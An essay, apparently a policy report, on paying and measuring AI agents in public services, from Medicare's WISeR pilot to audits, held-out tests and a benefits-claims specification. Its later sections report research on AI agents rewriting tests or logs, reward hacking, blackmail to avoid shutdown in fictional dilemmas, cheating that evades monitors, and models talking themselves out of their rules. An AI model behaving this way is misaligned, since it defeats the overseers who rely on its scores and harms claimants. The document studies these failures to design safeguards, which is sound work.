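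In Texas, the firm initially approved about 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The review therefore led to approval for nearly three in five of the requests that failed at first. These figures cover a short period in one state and don't show how many of the remaining 16% deserved approval. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but for a different mix of services.

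EFF sued the government for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that two firms refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which reviews requests in Washington state, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". A high refusal rate might still be right for these services, which CMS chose because they are prone to waste.

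Virtix was one of four firms that CMS challenged between January and March. The other letters were mostly about delays:

- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, some for as long as 23 days. The firms normally have three days to decide.
- In Arizona, CMS learned in late February that the firm had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- In Ohio, the firm's website for requests was still not working after CMS had extended the deadline by a month.

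One request in the released records went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. The letters and complaints show that the system worked badly, but not how many patients went without care they needed.

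The fee formula probably didn't cause most of these delays, since a firm earns nothing until it issues a refusal. The firms mainly blamed a rushed start. Before the launch, the Ohio firm, Innovaccer, told CMS it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which would have earned it no fees. But the formula gave the firms little reason to hurry, because lateness affects their pay only through the quality multiplier.

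The sums at stake are modest so far. The pilot's services cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024, but skin substitutes made up 83% of that, and most of the growth in spending on them came from higher prices. In January 2026 CMS cut their price to a flat national rate, which it expected to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. The other services cost $2.0 billion. About a fifth of all patients who used the pilot's services lived in its six states, so if spending is spread the same way, the pilot covers around $400 million a year excluding skin substitutes. A 20% fall would save about $80 million before fees, much less than Medicare should save from the lower price of skin substitutes.

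A planning document from June 2025, however, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions to the pilot. Delays like those in 2026 would be far more dangerous for cancer patients than for most patients now in it.

Congress has come close to stopping the pilot. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the pilot counts as a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. In June a Republican-led House committee voted to ban spending on the pilot. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a proposal to repeal it. The House bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so lawmakers may soon return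 to the question.

### Paying for activity, savings or results

Medicare pays its ordinary contractors differently for similar reviews. CMS bases their pay on what the reviews cost, according to the GAO's opinion, reprinted in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). These contracts apply the inputs-equal-outputs convention. A contractor paid this way gains nothing by refusing a valid claim or by finding a cheaper way to review one, because its pay falls with its costs.

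A third approach is to pay for patients' health outcomes, as Medicare's ACCESS model does for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that the model will expand to cover the lung disease COPD, drug and alcohol problems, and quitting smoking.

| Arrangement | What Medicare pays for | What a firm could gain from without helping patients |
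|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contractors | The cost of reviewing claims | Slow or expensive reviews |
| WISeR | Money saved by refusals | Wrong refusals that nobody overturns |
| ACCESS | Patients' results | Patients who would have improved anyway |

Payment by results comes closest to what patients want, but it makes attribution harder. In an invented example, a firm enrols 100 people just after a high blood pressure reading, and 40 of them reach the target within a year. If 30 would have reached it without the firm, because a single high reading is often temporary, the firm caused only 10 of the successes. A contract that pays for all 40 also encourages the firm to look for more people who would improve without its help.

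Results also take time to appear, so a government may be tempted to judge an AI agent by a figure it already publishes, such as the average waiting time on a benefit office's phone line. Suppose 100 callers each wait 20 minutes for staff. The office then installs an AI phone agent that answers 60 of them immediately, while the other 40 still wait 20 minutes. If the office counts every call, the average wait falls to 8 minutes.

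That may be a real improvement if the agent solves people's problems. But if it fails 30 of the 60 callers, and they call again and reach the agent at once, the total rises to 130 calls and the average falls to about 6 minutes, so the agent's failures improve the published figure. The office could avoid this by timing whole problems instead of calls, and by reporting separately how long people wait for a person.

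For WISeR, the closest equivalent would be a fee for each correct decision, whether the firm approves or refuses. CMS could build on its existing audits of decisions, but it would have to check a random sample that includes approvals and refusals nobody has challenged. Medicare would also have to pay for correct approvals, which save it nothing. That would make the scheme harder to present as paying for itself, but it would remove the firm's reason to prefer one answer over the other.

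## Which safeguards carry over from public services to AI agents?

Public services have used several safeguards against bad measures and gaming, including the random checks that a fee for correct decisions would require. Governments and statisticians developed these safeguards for people. An AI agent differs from a caseworker in ways that make some of them stronger and others nearly useless.

### How an agent differs from a caseworker

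A benefit office can give an agent the same claim 200 times, changing one detail, such as the claimant's name, to see whether the decisions change. An agent with no stored memory starts afresh each time. If it awards the benefit in 90 of 100 runs with one name and in 70 of 100 with another, the name made the difference. An audit of a caseworker can't show this so directly, because she decides each claim once and would remember it if she saw it again.

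The office can also copy the agent. One thorough test then covers every copy that runs with the same instructions and software, so the testing effort per claim is small. But those copies also share the same faults. If one caseworker in 100 misreads the rule on students' income, about 1% of students get a wrong decision, whereas all of them might if the agent misreads it.

Training also searches for loopholes much more thoroughly than staff do. A caseworker may think of a few ways to improve her figures and reject some as dishonest, whereas training tries thousands of behaviours and reinforces whatever scores well. Wang and colleagues argue that strong training pushes a model towards the evaluator's blind spots, because scoring high there takes less work than doing the task. Some agents rewrite the tests or logs that determine their score.

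A nurse who falsifies records can lose her licence and livelihood, but an AI agent has no licence or livelihood to lose. Penalties have to fall on the firm that supplies the agent, and they change its behaviour only if the firm then changes the agent.

### Held-out measures

The best evidence that England's waiting-time targets worked came from hospital data on treated patients and official death records, which nobody used to enforce the targets. The National Reference Test provides the same kind of check on exam grades.

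Keeping a separate test out of training carries over well to AI agents, because training can't adapt an agent to a score it never uses. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a weak grader, such a test revealed a decline that the reward didn't show.

People can still let a held-out score influence the agent by using it to choose between versions. Suppose a firm builds 20 versions of an agent, each of which decides 90% of claims correctly, and tests each on its own random sample of 400 held-out claims. The best of the 20 will typically score about 93% by luck alone. If the firm picks that version and advertises its score, it will overstate the agent's accuracy by about three points without any dishonesty. The firm needs to test the chosen version on new claims to get its final figure.

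### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A held-out test is worth little if it measures the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it claims to. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or skill at handling claims. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that go back to a 1955 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl:

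- Convergent validity: different tests of the same ability should give similar results.
- Discriminant validity: a test should agree less closely with tests of other abilities.

If a test of claims handling ranks agents in almost the same order as a test of polite writing, the claims test may be measuring politeness. Two further checks are whether a test covers every important part of the job (content validity) and whether it predicts performance in real work (predictive validity). A test made up of training-manual examples could fail both, because the claimants in manuals have complete documents and simple incomes.

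*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. A team of 29 experts read the papers that introduced each benchmark, published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test was a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
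| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used margins of error or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even where a paper gave a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. Researchers disagree, for example, on what "harmlessness" means. A test can also be too convenient. A mathematics exam that bans calculators uses easy numbers, so a good score on its questions doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

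These percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out most tests that companies publish themselves. But the finding that few papers reported margins of error is hard to dismiss, because checking for them takes little judgement.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers hold back some questions. On GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models scored well but did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data had included the old ones. A test can become less reliable even if nobody trains on its questions, because developers who compete on it keep the methods that happen to suit it.

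### Several sources that fail in different ways

Under Atkinson's principles, statisticians should look for independent evidence. A survey of patients in English emergency departments showed that the official waiting times were doubtful.

Adding measures helps only if they have different flaws. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a school that tests more subjects so that teachers can't concentrate on just two. The extra tests don't prevent cheating, because pupils can cheat on all of them.

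AI graders are especially prone to this problem. Suppose three graders each miss 20% of an agent's wrong decisions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same wrong decision only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share blind spots, that figure can rise to 20%, at which point two of the graders add nothing. Wang and colleagues warn that when developers alternate between training a model and training its evaluator, the two may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

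For a benefits agent, better sources would be the payment system, which shows whether the money went out; the claimant, who knows whether it arrived; and a tribunal, which can decide whether the amount was right. The agent must not be able to edit the evidence from any of them.

### Trials and margins of error

Atkinson also asked statisticians to test a measure before adopting it. The UK Statistics Authority wants new kinds of weights to appear first in an experimental series, so that users can comment before the weights affect the main statistics. The ONS adopted the new measure for benefits administration in 2025, while the measure was still labelled "statistics under development".

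A trial of this kind can reveal implausible results, but it can't reveal much gaming, because nobody yet gains from raising the measure. A health service can't first try a target on a copy of its hospitals, but an AI developer can include the incentive in the trial. The developer can train a copy of the agent on the proposed reward, using simulated claimants, and read what the copy does to earn points. Researchers caught some of the AI tutors' tricks this way.

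Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could exploit a measure before adopting it. Experienced caseworkers would be good at this because they know which shortcuts the rules leave open. A developer can also try the measure on a copy of the AI model. But a more capable model may find loopholes that the caseworkers and the copy missed, so the developer has to repeat the trial for each new model.

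A trial should also report a margin of error, because chance affects an agent's score just as it affects a surgeon's death rate. If an agent decides 95% of 400 audited claims correctly, the margin is about 2 points either way, so another agent that scores 96% may be no better. Running the same 400 claims ten times averages out variation in the agent's own answers, but the office needs to test more claims to estimate more precisely how the agent would do on claims outside the trial.

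The margin matters most when an office decides whether to let an agent deal with claimants. Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a bad agent is worse than failing a good one, because the bad agent is put to work while the good one only has to try again. An office that accepts this should approve an agent only if the low end of its margin is good enough. It would reject some good agents, and claimants would wait longer for any improvement those agents could have brought.

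Margins of error account for chance in which claims are sampled, but not for a mistake that affects every claim, such as all the auditors misreading the same rule.

### Withdrawing a measure that fails

In 2018 the ONS withdrew its count of benefit case files because Universal Credit had made it misleading. This protected users from a false figure, but the pandemic delayed the search for a replacement, and for about seven years the statistics couldn't show whether benefits administration had become more productive.

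An office can withdraw an AI agent's reward just as easily, but the agent keeps the habits it learned from the reward. An agent that learned to close difficult claims early will keep doing so. The office therefore has to withdraw the agent as well, which requires either a saved earlier version without the habit or staff who can take over the work. If the office has already dismissed its caseworkers, it may have to keep a bad agent.

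Somebody also loses money or pride in a withdrawal, so it helps to agree on the conditions for it before anyone has a stake in the result. Manheim suggests setting a review date and naming events that would trigger an earlier review. For a firm's agent, the contract should include both the date and the events.

### Conditions that nothing can outweigh

Some failures are serious enough that good performance elsewhere shouldn't make up for them. For example, an agent that unlawfully refuses a valid claim shouldn't be able to offset the refusal by writing clearer letters. A pass-or-fail condition on lawfulness prevents this trade, while giving lawfulness a weight in the overall score only determines how much clearer the letters must be to offset the refusal.

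Such conditions have a mixed record among people. The four-hour target probably saved lives, but it also drew effort towards patients who were about to reach the limit. A limit can even become a target. Manheim mentions limits on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews close to the maximum, so some crews may now work more than before.

The evidence from AI training is better but still modest. Strict conditions recovered some of the quality a medical model had lost in training and roughly halved how often an AI tutor gave away the solution, but they did not eliminate either problem. Their effect is also limited by how well the judge checks whether they are met.

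Conditions can also make training harder. If an untrained agent breaks at least one condition on every claim, every attempt gets the same failing score, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Developers should probably keep the list of conditions short and use weights for everything that allows reasonable trade-offs, such as speed.

### Audits, secrecy and criteria fixed afterwards

Spot checks have caught dishonest and careless record-keeping in hospitals, and supervised retests confirmed cheating in Chicago's schools. Audits also deter misconduct, because a caseworker who knows about them may follow the rules before anyone checks her work.

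Rare audits with large penalties can deter a caseworker, but they may not stop an AI agent from learning to game claims, because training responds only to penalties that are actually applied. Suppose gaming one claim earns an agent 1 point, auditors check one claim in 100, and an agent they catch loses 150 points. Gaming then loses half a point per claim on average (1 − 150/100), so a caseworker who did the sum would stop. But over 100 gamed claims, there is a 37% chance that no audit takes place, in which case training rewards gaming every time. It is safer to check every claim during training, using old cases for which the office already knows the right answer.

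A deployed agent doesn't learn from an audit unless the firm retrains it, but the office can still use the audit to see how well the agent is doing, and the results give the firm a reason to fix it. Auditors need to choose payments at random, because if they always picked large ones, the firm could make the agent careful with those and careless with the rest.

Secrecy works for exams, where pupils know the syllabus but not the questions. Manheim notes that it becomes less effective as people receive their rewards and infer what earned them. This happens much faster in training, where an algorithm receives thousands of scores and will learn what a secret reward measures. Secrecy therefore can't protect a training reward, but it can protect a held-out test whose scores are never fed back to the algorithm.

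Another option is to choose the criteria after the work is done, so that nobody can prepare for them. This could be unfair, since whoever picks the criteria could also pick the winner. To limit this, Manheim proposes announcing a list of measures in advance, letting the later choice only drop measures or set their weights, and giving that choice to someone with no interest in the result. This could work for deciding a firm's bonus at the end of a year, but it would be unfair to claimants if they couldn't find out which standards the agent should have met.

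Manheim also suggests random weights, which make gaming less attractive to people because they can't tell what will be rewarded. This deterrent doesn't carry over to training. If the weight on speed is 1 for half of the claims and 3 for the other half, chosen at random, the algorithm is in effect maximising a reward with a fixed weight of 2, and any loophole earns the same reward on average as it would under that fixed weight.

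### Can character replace professional ethics?

Many people who could game a measure apparently don't. The investigations of English hospital trusts and Chicago classrooms found evidence of deliberate cheating in only a small minority. Fear of getting caught explains some of this restraint, and professional ethics presumably explains some too, but these findings don't show how much each contributes.

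Measurement may also weaken the ethics it relies on. Manheim warns that measuring performance can discourage people who do their job because they care about it, and cites research by Rasul and colleagues that found civil servants were more effective when they had more autonomy.

AI companies try to give models something similar through character training, which teaches a model values and not only tasks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report experiments at Anthropic on its own older models. They used fictional dilemmas, such as whether an AI should blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown:

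| Training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI's ethical reasons | about 3% |

Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data. It also improved results on a broader audit. Training on near-copies of the test raised the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the audits, so its main effect was to make the test less reliable. The results suggest that a model can learn something from reasons that it doesn't learn from examples alone.

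Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, is less optimistic. He reports that training of this kind often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also worries that supervisors may lose a way to notice trouble. Some newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so what they do write down reveals less about why they acted.

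These two accounts are compatible, because the broad improvements came from training data that the researchers had refined repeatedly, and a finite set of tests can miss a lot. It matters more for a benefit office that Kutasov and colleagues explicitly don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to game a reward in training that encourages gaming.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested that situation in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They used character training to teach a small open model five rules, including "never game an evaluation", and then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They tested it on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Without character training, cheating on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat, even when the researchers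 kept rewarding them for following the rules.

The character-trained models kept some of their character and still cheated less on unrelated writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used words like "grateful". But their hacks on some of the programming tasks were harder for automated monitors to catch.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Character training slowed the change in the models but had little effect on their final behaviour. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without character training. One such argument was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". This is worryingly similar to how a professional might talk herself into an exception.

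The model tested was far smaller than the leading systems, and character training might last better in larger ones. Explaining the rules also made little difference in this test, but one of the explanations oddly derived honesty and the avoidance of harm from loyalty to America. Even so, an office shouldn't expect character training to make up for a reward that encourages gaming. Character training is more useful in situations that the reward doesn't cover, as ethics is for staff.

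### A specification for an agent that handles benefit claims

Suppose an office wants an agent to interview housing benefit claimants, collect their documents and decide how much to pay them. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Output | One claim, from first contact to the end of any appeal. If the person returns about the same need within six months, it is still the same claim. |
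| Quality | How close the payment is to the amount due, and how late the decision comes |
| Baseline | Staff handle a randomly chosen fifth of all claims in the same months |
| Weights | £1 underpaid counts three times as much as £1 overpaid, and each late day counts as £5 |
| Bounds | No credit for paying more or less than the amount due, or for deciding before day 10 |
| Conditions | The agent gives a legal reason for every refusal, never closes a claim without a decision unless the claimant withdraws it, and never alters earlier records |
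| Held-out checks | Tribunal rulings, a survey of people who gave up, and fresh test claims for each new version |
| Withdrawal | The office stops using the score and the agent if the score improves for two quarters while any held-out check gets worse |

Each claim counts once, whatever its size, because weighting by average payment, as the ONS does, would teach an agent to favour large claims. Ministers set and publish the weights. The firm's fee is mostly fixed, with only a small bonus for its score, because strong rewards for the measured part of a job tend to damage the unmeasured parts.

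With *o* for the pounds overpaid each month, *u* for the pounds underpaid and *l* for the days after day 10, the cost of a claim is

cost = *o* + 3*u* + 5*l*

and the agent's score is

score = average cost of staff's claims − average cost of the agent's claims.

Independent reviewers work out the amount due by taking 1,000 random claims from each group and interviewing the claimants again, without seeing the original decision. The sample includes people who gave up on their claims. If one of them was due £300 a month, the claim counts as £300 underpaid, so the agent can't gain by driving people away.

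| Average per claim | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | £12 | £10 |
| Underpaid | £8 | £9 |
| Days late | 6 | 1 |
| Cost | £66 | £42 |

The agent scores £24. If the cost varies between claims with a standard deviation of £110, the margin of error is about £10 either way, so the agent's lead is probably not due to luck. But the agent is ahead mainly because it is fast. If a late day counts as £1 and an underpaid pound counts ten times as much as an overpaid one, staff do better, costing £98 per claim compared with £101 for the agent. The office should publish both results and let ministers defend their choice.

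If the withdrawal condition is met, the office restores the previous version of the agent and gives the most urgent claims to staff. The caseworkers who handle the baseline claims stay in practice and can take on these urgent claims, although they could not absorb all the work at once.

The specification can still fail because the agent compiles the file. Suppose reviewers can't reach 200 of the 1,000 people in the agent's sample, many of whom have no fixed address or working phone. The reviewers then have to work out what those people are due from the file. If the agent never asked someone whether they care for a disabled relative, which would entitle them to more, the reviewers would calculate the same low amount the agent paid and record no error. Skipping the question also shortens interviews and speeds up decisions, so a firm that kept whichever version of the agent scored best would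 tend to keep one that skipped it.

If 100 of the 200 lost £150 a month this way, the true average underpayment would be £15 higher, which adds £45 to the cost. The agent would then cost £87 per claim, £21 more than staff, but its score would still show it as £24 cheaper. The held-out checks could easily miss this too, because people who don't know about the extra money don't appeal, and a survey would have the same trouble reaching them.

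The random baseline is one way to catch it. Claims were assigned to staff or the agent at random, so carers should be about equally common in both groups. If staff record a caring role in 15% of claims and the agent in 5%, the agent is probably failing to ask. But somebody has to think to compare that answer, and the next version of the agent may skip a different question.
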